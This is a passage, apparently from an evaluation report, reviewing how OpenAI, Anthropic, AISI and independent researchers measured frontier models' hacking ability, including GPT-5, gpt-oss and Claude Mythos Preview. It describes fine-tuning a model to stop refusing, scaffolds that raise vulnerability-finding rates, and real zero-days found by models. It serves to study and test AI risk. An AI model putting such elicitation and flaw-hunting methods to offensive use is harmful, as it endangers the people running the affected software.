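The choice of ordinary agent made a larger difference. GPT-5 averaged about 53% in OpenCode and 50% in Pi, which ran for less time and often stopped exploring earlier when an attempt was going badly. That resembles OpenAI's explanation for gpt-5-thinking's poor results on the range. The team also tried two prompts with extra instructions about security, and Codex scored lower with both.

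Dhakal and colleagues compared their runs with MAPTA's published score instead of rerunning MAPTA. They planted a fresh flag in each task, so GPT-5 couldn't have memorised the answers, but it may still have seen the public tasks in training. Even so, the results suggest that much of GPT-5's web-hacking ability was available to anyone with a good coding agent, even without XBOW's platform.

### Which claim XBOW's results weaken

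XBOW did not test whether GPT-5 met the High threshold, and de Moor and Ziegler wrote that they were "not disputing OpenAI's own assessment". Their live results don't settle the question either, because the agent had already been breaching live targets with Sonnet and Gemini. If breaching live targets were enough for High, earlier models would have qualified too, and the threshold would need reviewing more than the GPT-5 result.

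OpenAI's comparison with o3 holds up less well. De Moor and Ziegler reported that they "didn't get much joy out of o3", whereas GPT-5 beat every model they had previously integrated. Together with Pattern Labs' finding, this is fair evidence that GPT-5 was the better hacker and that OpenAI's own tests had failed to detect the difference. XBOW's results do not directly contradict OpenAI's claim, because the claim was about two sets of tests and XBOW published no score for o3.

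XBOW's results cast the most doubt on the claim that GPT-5 does not enable the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. XBOW's agent used GPT-5 to find and exploit flaws in systems that companies were actually running. OpenAI could reply that these were flaws in web applications, which it has since described as having limited operational relevance compared with flaws in operating systems. Neither company defined "operationally relevant" in August, so the claim is difficult to test.

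Academic researchers found flaws of another kind. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 in OpenHands, a general-purpose coding scaffold, on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects that Google's automated service already tests continuously with random inputs. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which the researchers traced by hand to 22 distinct zero-days. These were memory errors, a class that accounts for most of the severe flaws in several large companies' software. The researchers didn't build working attacks, so their results are evidence only about discovery, while the sentence covers both discovery and exploitation.

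In the same study, GPT-5's results depended heavily on its settings. It reproduced 7.7% of 300 known flaws with minimal reasoning effort and 22.0% with high effort. The ability to find zero-days predates GPT-5, since the older GPT-4.1 found seven in the same search.

The most awkward evidence comes from OpenAI's own product, Aardvark, a security agent powered by GPT-5. It had already been in service for several months when OpenAI announced it in *Introducing Aardvark*. Aardvark reads code, looks for flaws and tries to trigger each one in an isolated environment to confirm that it is exploitable. It had found "meaningful vulnerabilities" in OpenAI's own code, and ten of the flaws it found in open-source software had been listed in the CVE database. A CVE entry doesn't establish that a flaw is severe, and human engineers review Aardvark's findings, but a tool like this clearly helps people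 find flaws that matter to them.

The sentence was probably accurate about what GPT-5 did in 50 turns on Pattern Labs' challenges, but it was too broad as a general statement about the model, at least for discovery. The evidence on exploitation is weaker, because XBOW's live successes were in web software and Wang and colleagues did not go beyond crashes. None of the evidence shows GPT-5 *automating* the work to the standard that High requires.

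### What the lower-bound warning changed

OpenAI had warned that its capture-the-flag scores were likely lower bounds, because "additional scaffolding or improved capability elicitation could substantially increase observed performance". The card includes a similar warning about all its tests of dangerous abilities. De Moor and Ziegler quoted the capture-the-flag warning and presented their own work as a demonstration of it.

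The warning was correct but had no apparent effect. Because the test results were only a lower bound on GPT-5's ability, OpenAI needed to estimate how much more ability an attacker could draw out before concluding that the model was below High. The cyber assessment contains no such estimate. It also compares scores with thresholds without giving the thresholds' values, so readers can't work out the safety margin. METR, a non-profit that tested GPT-5 for risks from autonomous AI, did state a margin, but OpenAI's cyber verdict makes no allowance for the error that the warning describes.

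OpenAI could reasonably have thought that the gap was too large for better elicitation to close. Its testers had used scaffolding and a version of the model trained not to refuse, and gpt-5-thinking still failed scenarios that OpenAI considered light. Later results are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. In November OpenAI again listed GPT-5 as failing four of the original scenarios, with 16 trials each, while GPT-5-Codex, a version for coding, solved two of them. Further training of a closely related model had brought out some more ability, but solving two light scenarios is far short of High capability.

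In the same card, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High for biological risk and turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took this precaution only for biology, not for cyber risk. It described the model as on the cusp of the biological threshold, so it may have applied the same standard to both risks and judged that GPT-5 was further from the cyber threshold.

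### From "does not meet" to "cannot rule out"

OpenAI adopted the precautionary approach for cyber six months later. The table sets its decisions beside some of Irregular's results.

| Model | Date | OpenAI's decision on cyber | Irregular's turn limit | Irregular's hardest tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Below High | 50 | 0 of 4 hard challenges |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Below High | Not given | 0 of 6 hard challenges |
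| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Below High | 1,000 | No multi-stage scenarios |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Treated as High | 1,000 | No multi-stage scenarios |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Treated as High | 1,000 | 5 of 5 hard challenges, 5 of 11 multi-stage scenarios |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained to work across several context windows by condensing its earlier work, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the model solved most of the range when it could use up to ten context windows. Irregular didn't have time to make full use of compaction and found the model similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. On Irregular's enlarged set, GPT-5 solved one of six hard challenges and the newer model solved none. Irregular's limited use of compaction is a plausible reason why it and OpenAI ranked the two models differently.

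OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such evidence, advised against classifying the model as High. But it recommended that OpenAI keep making sure outside testers drew out enough of its models' ability.

In December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gave capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported both scores, along with OpenAI's observation that its models could work alone for longer. The jump therefore reflects longer runs as well as a better model, and the two scores alone don't measure how much each contributed. OpenAI also said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

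OpenAI still placed GPT-5.2-Codex below the threshold that month because it judged the model not consistent enough. In the model's card, OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes are incompatible with hacking at scale. Mistakes can alert defenders, but XBOW's validators are designed to filter out failed exploits, so a consistency score measured without such a scaffold may underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could achieve.

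GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber. It had passed what OpenAI calls canary thresholds, which are scores on three benchmarks that together suggest a model *might* be High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), success on all three is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be High. The company said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but treated it as High because it could not "rule out the possibility".

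The new model solved 80% of the range scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but it only matched the older model on professional capture-the-flag tasks. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI used to measure consistency, the new model scored 90% and the older one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks from that benchmark, so the difference is about one task.

Outside testing showed little sign of a jump in hacking ability. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, neither of which OpenAI had treated as High. The model failed every scenario in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Irregular called the High label a conservative deployment choice, which is a fair description.

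Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out that qualification in a public post that called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Fortune (2026) quoted the post along with the company's statement that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks. Altman's post presented a precaution as a fact about the model, as the GPT-5 card had done with a low score.

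OpenAI released the model even though it treated it as High. Logged-in users got its advanced hacking abilities by default, with automated monitoring of their requests. Those who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity, and OpenAI could send some traffic to a weaker model or restrict an account. Because of these options, a developer gives up much less by taking precautions with a closed model than with an open-weight one.

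A month later OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as High "even though we cannot be certain that it actually has these ...". The model scored 73% on OpenAI's range, slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex, but it solved five of Irregular's 11 multi-stage scenarios, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. If OpenAI had required clear outside evidence before acting, it would have had a stronger case in March than in February.

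OpenAI attributed the change to its models' scores on its own benchmarks, and there is no sign that XBOW's results prompted it. The new rule wouldn't necessarily have led to a different decision in August 2025, because OpenAI applies the precaution only to models that pass the canary thresholds, and GPT-5's scores were low. If weak elicitation keeps a model's scores below those thresholds, the rule doesn't correct the error.

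## OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight release

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller has about 21 billion and runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. Because OpenAI could not recall the models once they were released, it had to estimate beforehand what a determined attacker could do with them.

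OpenAI took the risk of underestimating hacking ability much more seriously than Meta had with Llama 3.1. It trained gpt-oss-120b further to maximize its hacking ability, and concluded that even this version was below the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Later tests have not overturned that conclusion, but they showed that both gpt-oss models can help find flaws in real software, an ability that OpenAI's tests hardly measured.

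### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

The method comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI. They objected that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Since that figure describes only the published version, they trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible, once in biology and once in hacking, a process they called malicious fine-tuning.

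OpenAI's researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They also assumed the adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch, since anyone who could would gain little from the release.

OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The model had a command line, security tools and a web browser that blocked sites with published solutions. OpenAI kept the professional-level tasks out of training and used them for the final test, along with a five-scenario cyber range like the one it used for GPT-5.

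The extra training achieved little. On the professional tasks, the retrained model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error, and it remained three percentage points below o3. On the range, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss solved any scenario unaided. Wallace and colleagues report some successes when the models were given a rough plan of attack, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports none.

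Wallace and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and improving the model's use of a browser. In hacking, the original model had never refused a test task, and the browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with security, because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, or dropped a promising approach and guessed the answer. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in the general skills needed to avoid such mistakes.

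OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High for either biology or hacking, even after the additional training. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model. Meta never linked its cyber scores to the release of Llama 3.1 as explicitly.

It is still unclear what result would have stopped the release. METR (2025), the non-profit that also tested GPT-5, reviewed the method at OpenAI's request and asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process". It later added that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication, and it could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven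 recommendations on elicitation. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge the release itself, or to consider an actor with a larger budget who might retrain the model and publish the result for others.

### A brief look at scaffolding

Wallace and colleagues write that they "briefly" investigated scaffolding for hacking and found that it helped little. In their main experiment, the model proposed several actions at each step and then chose the best one. In another, they trained gpt-oss on successful runs by a different OpenAI model. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

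This is weak evidence about scaffolding in general, because a model that chooses among its own suggestions still has the same tools and judgement. The scaffold did not check whether an attack had worked, which Naptime's did, or make the model continue when it gave up, which Irregular later did with GPT-5.3-Codex. A better scaffold can reduce several of the failures that Wallace and colleagues list, such as stopping too soon and losing time to slow commands.

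OpenAI acknowledged several limits in its tests of gpt-oss's hacking ability. It described its tools as basic and cited research in which a scaffold that divided work among several agents improved performance. It also noted that its training data contained no real zero-days. Outside reviewers recommended applying one form of scaffolding to all the evaluations, but OpenAI declined because it expected little further gain.

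In the model card, OpenAI repeats its GPT-5 warning that the capture-the-flag scores are probably lower bounds. The warning is honest, but it fits poorly with the purpose of a worst-case study, which is to give an estimate that the true figure should not exceed.

Wallace and colleagues did estimate what persistence alone would achieve. They fitted a curve to the model's success rate over repeated attempts, allowing for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail for the same reason:

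pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are. They are fully independent when α is 1, and each further attempt adds less when α is lower. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional tasks.

Wallace and colleagues thought that so many attempts would probably deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private. An open-weight model suits such a private search well because the attacker can run it on their own machines, where nobody else can see or limit the attempts.

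### No other open-weight models in the hacking tests

OpenAI wrote that it gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do little to limit risk once the weights were public. In biology, it therefore compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It retrained gpt-oss for these tests but not the other three, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates their worst-case capabilities.

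This error makes OpenAI's estimate more cautious, because it exaggerates the gap between gpt-oss and its rivals. The retrained gpt-oss was still only slightly ahead of its rivals on most of the biology tests, so equal treatment would probably have strengthened OpenAI's case.

A more basic problem is that the hacking tests include no other open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their only baseline, on the grounds that even the most capable released models were well below High for hacking. The model card likewise covers whether the release would advance the abilities of open models in biology, but not in hacking. Yet in discussing both risks, Wallace and colleagues call the added risk small, partly because of how gpt-oss compares with existing open models, even though they had not made that comparison for hacking.

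OpenAI can monitor how people use o3, and some attackers would surely accept a slightly weaker model to avoid that. This weakens any argument by OpenAI that a weaker model would add little because attackers already had access to o3, which refused only 0.7% of the hacking tasks.

### The Linux flaw that o3 found

The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 itself could do little harm. Wallace and colleagues judged that leading models were "well below the skill of expert offensive cybersecurity researchers". Before they published, the security researcher Sean Heelan had reported in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (May 2025) that o3 had found a previously unknown vulnerability (a zero-day) in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

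Heelan had been examining a kernel component that shares files over a network, so an attacker might reach its flaws remotely. As a test, he used a flaw he had already found by hand, a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, with no scaffold or tools, and ran the same request 100 times. The model found the flaw in eight runs and reported no flaw in 66. Heelan also counted 28 false positives, though the three counts add up to 102, not 100. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

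He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, covering all the commands the component handles. The model found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, but in the other reports Heelan noticed a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. To spot it, o3 had to work out how two simultaneous connections could interfere with each other. Heelan put the ratio of useful to useless reports at about 1 to 50.

Heelan's finding does not show that o3 had High capability in cybersecurity. He chose the software, explained its design, told the model which class of flaw to look for, and recognised the one valuable report among many bad ones. He did not report building a working exploit. He concluded that o3 could make expert researchers much more productive but would not replace them.

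The result does show that OpenAI's test did not measure the ability to find operationally relevant flaws. A remotely reachable flaw in the Linux kernel is operationally relevant by any reasonable definition, and o3 could find one despite scoring zero on the range. At a success rate as low as the 1% that o3 achieved on Heelan's larger input, the 16 attempts that OpenAI allowed per capture-the-flag task would also usually all fail.

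### What gpt-oss recognised in selected code

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, had found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The flaw gave researchers a good test for gpt-oss. OpenAI's training data for gpt-oss ended in June 2024, so the models could not have memorised the flaw from its public description.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort gave eight small or cheap models the one function that contained the flaw, along with some context, such as the fact that a particular value came from the network. All eight recognised the flaw from a single request, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. Fort is chief scientist at AISLE, which uses AI to find and fix software flaws. He argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, and AISLE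 sells such a system.

A reader then pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw after FreeBSD's developers had fixed the code. Fort confirmed this. In three runs on the corrected function, gpt-oss-20b raised a false alarm every time, while gpt-oss-120b correctly called the code safe every time. A model that reports a flaw in both versions may have learned only that this kind of code looks suspicious, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weaker than it first appears.

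The two models also differed on harder code. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the whole problem in one reply, while gpt-oss-20b failed. Fort's prompt had included a hint about where to look. However, gpt-oss-20b correctly answered a simple exercise in which the code looked dangerous but was safe, and gpt-oss-120b did not.

Fort also gave the models details of FreeBSD's defences and asked how an attacker might use the flaw. They produced plausible outlines, but none proposed the method that Mythos Preview had used, and Fort did not test any of their ideas. He acknowledged that his results did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw on their own, and were an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search.

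### From one function to a whole kernel

AISLE built a scanner called nano-analyzer to test the models without choosing the function for them to examine. Fort's *System Over Model* describes the scanner as deliberately simple. A model first writes a short briefing on each file, covering what the file does and where untrusted data enters. It then looks for flaws using that briefing and some worked examples. In the last stage, it reviews each suspected flaw several times and can search the rest of the code for evidence, before a final check decides which findings to keep. The scanner never runs the code it examines.

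Fort gave the scanner the whole FreeBSD file, with 1,653 lines, before and after the fix. clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, later ran the same scanner on about 50 files. clearbluejar is a security researcher with no stated link to AISLE, though he or she sells a course on building such systems. The results for gpt-oss on the FreeBSD flaw were:

| Test | Code the model received | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
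|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, single request | One function | Found it in 3 of 3 runs; false alarm on the fixed code in 3 of 3 | Found it in 3 of 3; no false alarms |
| Fort, nano-analyzer | One file | Found it in 2 of 3 runs; no false alarms about it on the fixed code | Found it in 3 of 3; no false alarms about it |
| clearbluejar, nano-analyzer | About 50 files | Missed it in the first full run; kept it in 11 of 14 repeats of the review stage | Not tested |

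gpt-oss-20b raised a false alarm on the corrected function every time it was asked directly, but never when the scanner made it review its own findings. The weights were the same in both tests. The change is striking, though with three runs per cell, the exact rates mean little.

AISLE then used GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, to scan the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, in ten hours. The scan is therefore not direct evidence about gpt-oss. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 the scanner rated highest, with help from other AI tools, and reported several bugs to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one of them. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, and FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how severe it was. All of AISLE's work that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD and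 the tests of six models, cost less than $100.

When Fort later gave the gpt-oss models the file with the 26-year-old error, gpt-oss-20b detected it in all three runs and gpt-oss-120b in all four. A scan with gpt-oss would therefore probably have found the same error, though the finding might have been lost among the false alarms. Of 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier with its full system, the scanner reliably detected only a handful.

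### An apparent miss and a pile of false alarms

clearbluejar's rerun is more informative than Fort's about how gpt-oss-20b behaves when nobody has picked out the right file. The roughly 50 files held 20,000 lines of code. The model flagged 173 possible flaws, and the scanner kept 21 as valid. The FreeBSD flaw was not among them. The model had flagged it, but in three rounds of review it rated the finding uncertain, then valid, then uncertain again, so the scanner dropped it.

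A tester who stopped after the first run would have reported that gpt-oss-20b could not find the flaw. When clearbluejar repeated the review, the finding survived in 11 of 14 tries. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, which clearbluejar also tested, missed the flaw on its first run and then found it in all 17 repeats.

The figure of 11 in 14 somewhat overstates how well the model would do in a whole search, because it covers only the review stage, after the model had already flagged the right code. clearbluejar also knew which rejected finding was real. Someone looking for an unknown flaw would have had to review all 47 findings marked uncertain again, and some of the false ones would have passed too.

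False alarms were the more serious obstacle. clearbluejar checked all 30 findings that the scanner had kept from Gemma's run and found one real defect, which was not the flaw in question. The 21 from gpt-oss-20b were about as poor. clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model had to trace whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. This stage cut gpt-oss-20b's findings from 21 to four and Gemma's from 30 to five. It also kept the report of the real FreeBSD flaw, which was in neither original list. A person still has to check the remaining findings, but that takes much less work. The hosted models for all of clearbluejar's experiments cost about $12.

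One extra scaffolding stage, written by one person, made a model's output much more useful without any retraining, whereas OpenAI considered scaffolding minimally effective. OpenAI's measurement may well be correct, but it tested a different kind of scaffold on a different kind of task, so the result doesn't carry over to searching real code.

### Semgrep's failed replication

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) is the main evidence on the other side. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw and a simple request to find the vulnerability, running each model eight times. No model gave a fully correct answer. GPT-5.4 came closest, naming the right function and part of the mechanism in two runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven runs, but only after naming a different problem. The two models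 that Semgrep describes as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, had one partial success in their combined 16 runs.

When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 identified the flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight runs, and Qwen did so in six. Semgrep still concluded that none of the models could find the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". It argued that discovering a flaw is far harder than verifying one, and that finding a known flaw means little unless the tester also reports the number of false alarms.

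Semgrep did not test gpt-oss, and its results conflict with AISLE's less than the headline suggests. Both found that models do well when someone selects the right function. Their results differ on whole files, but so did their set-ups. GPT-5.4 gave a partly correct answer in two of eight runs with a simple request, but found the flaw in the same file in all three runs with nano-analyzer. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, because Semgrep gave full credit only if the flaw was the model's main finding, while nano-analyzer can report many findings. The rest probably comes from nano-analyzer's briefing, worked examples and repeated reviews. If so, Semgrep's failed replication is partly another case of underelicitation.

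Vidoc Security, another company in the field, ran its own replication and concluded that public models already had the abilities Anthropic had described. All these companies have products to sell, and none ran a controlled comparison of set-ups on previously unknown flaws.

Semgrep's broader argument still holds. An attacker who wants to use an unknown flaw has to choose a target, find the flaw, recognise it among the false alarms and build an attack that works. The gpt-oss tests cover finding the flaw fairly well and recognising it only partly. The FreeBSD flaw was also a relatively easy example, since Fort himself calls it a straightforward buffer overflow.

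### Which of OpenAI's claims the results contradict

None of these results contradicts OpenAI's central claim that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High for hacking even after further training. In December 2025 OpenAI described High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions. Finding flaws is not enough to meet that standard. Neither Fort nor clearbluejar had gpt-oss build a working exploit, so their results can't confirm the claim either.

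OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss scored below o3 also stands, because it concerned particular exercises and nobody has contradicted those scores. But neither those scores nor the hit rates from tests by Heelan, Fort and clearbluejar show whether gpt-oss is worse than o3 at finding flaws in real code. Heelan tested o3 on Linux, while Fort and clearbluejar tested gpt-oss mainly on FreeBSD, and the models were given different amounts of help.

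The results qualify the claim that OpenAI had estimated the worst case. OpenAI made a serious attempt, but it aimed the extra training at capture-the-flag tasks and did not test how well the model searched real code. Wallace and colleagues had named private searches of open-source code as a use for which hundreds of attempts might be feasible. Within a year, people with very small budgets had built scaffolds that made the unmodified models useful for part of that work. The adversary OpenAI considered, with a seven-figure budget, could presumably do more.

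The evidence on marginal risk is mixed. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, both available before gpt-oss, also recognised the FreeBSD flaw when Fort supplied the function, so the release added nothing new for that task. But gpt-oss-120b did better than both on the OpenBSD flaw, and it was the only open model in Fort's tests that never raised a false alarm on the corrected FreeBSD function. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 both beat it on the exercise with safe code that looked dangerous. Fort's samples are too small to rank the models with confidence, and his results came eight months after the release, too late to inform it.

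## Claude Mythos Preview and tests of its earlier version

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had exploited the FreeBSD flaw, and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Within weeks, several outside commentators had reached a lower estimate of its ability than Anthropic's, concluding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was generally available, was about as capable. They relied on tests by the UK's AISI, but AISI had tested an earlier and weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

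### What Anthropic claimed

In its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Project Glasswing was a limited-access programme for defenders. Anthropic gave the model to large technology companies such as Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. It planned to release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

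The technical evidence came from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that the model scored near the maximum on most of their existing benchmarks, so they had it look for new flaws in real software instead. They used a simple scaffold in which they ran Anthropic's ordinary coding agent in an isolated environment, gave it a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, and had another copy of the model check each report.

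They also repeated an experiment with flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned those flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic kept the details of the rest private and published cryptographic hashes of its reports, which would later let anyone confirm that it had not changed them. On the day of the launch, the programmer Simon Willison checked one of the public examples in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), tracing OpenBSD's fix to code that was 27 years old. This confirmed the flaw and its age, but not how the model had found it.

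### How GPT-5.5 came to look equal

AISI had tested Mythos Preview before launch. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never completed the attack on the industrial control system.

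AISI then tested GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and beat Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to catch up, and Axios took the results as a sign that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. The Decoder's headline was *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On 13 May, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that anyone could get GPT-5.5.

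The range results were weak evidence of equal ability. A model that succeeds half the time has about a 17% chance of succeeding three or fewer times in ten attempts, so a score of three against two is compatible with a large difference in ability. The results were also poor evidence of the ability to find unknown flaws in mature software, which was what mattered for Project Glasswing. People had planted the weaknesses in AISI's exercises and ranges.

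### Two versions of one model

AISI published new results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* on the same day as Schneier's post. By then it had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a copy saved later in the model's development. The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

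Some readers took this to mean that the model had improved since its launch. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that it appeared to have "gained new capabilities". A month later, the research group Epoch AI gave a different account in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished between an "early" version, taken from an internal checkpoint, and a much stronger "April" version, which Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April. AISI's first test used the early version, which Anthropic had already improved on by the day of the announcement, and its second test used the April version.

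Epoch AI wrote that "some" benchmark results came from the early version but did not list them all. These include AISI's first results for expert tasks and both ranges. Epoch AI also lists an early-version score on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which a model reads reports about attackers and writes rules to detect them. It judged the early version "very close to GPT-5.5" but did not quantify its ability. The commentators had therefore described the tested version fairly accurately, but they mistakenly applied the result to the version that Anthropic was withholding, an error they could not easily have avoided.

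To compare the April version with other models, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into an index. It then fitted a straight line to the progress of leading models since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of that line each new model was.

| Measure | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, April version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
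| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in AISI's later post |
| Cooling Tower, completed attempts | None | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Months ahead of Epoch AI's trend (90% interval) | No estimate | 7 (3 to 13) | 3 (1 to 5) |

The range scores alone don't prove that the April version was better than GPT-5.5. With ten attempts each, two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. Cooling Tower is further evidence that the April version was better, but it also had only ten attempts per model.

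Epoch AI's index is based on more data, but its intervals for the two models overlap between three and five months. Epoch AI called the evidence of a big jump unambiguous. That is a fair description of the jump from the earlier trend, because the whole interval for the April version lies above that trend, but the size of the lead over GPT-5.5 is much less certain.

The index also isn't fully independent of Anthropic. Much of the April version's lead came from AISI's ranges, two new benchmarks called ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Anthropic helped create SCONE-bench and ran its own models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch AI describes SCONE-bench as a set of 405 contracts, but the perfect score it uses for Mythos Preview appears to come from an Anthropic post about an updated set of 12.

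### What easier tests could not show

Even if run on the right version of Claude Mythos Preview, many of the tests available in April and May could not have distinguished its hacking ability from GPT-5.5's. AISI's narrow suite was already too easy for both models. Each could reliably solve the suite's six longest tasks, though GPT-5.5 needed more than the usual token budget for one.

Other benchmarks had a similar ceiling, sometimes below 100%. CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws that Wang and colleagues had used to test GPT-5, includes some descriptions too vague to identify the intended flaw. Epoch AI treated 95% as the highest achievable score and suspected that the real limit was lower. When two models score near such a limit, a small difference between them may reflect faulty tasks more than ability.

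Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built a harder test. Their *ExploitBench* (2026) uses 41 flaws that Google has since fixed in V8, the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser. For each flaw, Google offered $10,000 to the first researcher to submit a working exploit. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, which identifies the flaw, and has to turn that flaw into an attack.

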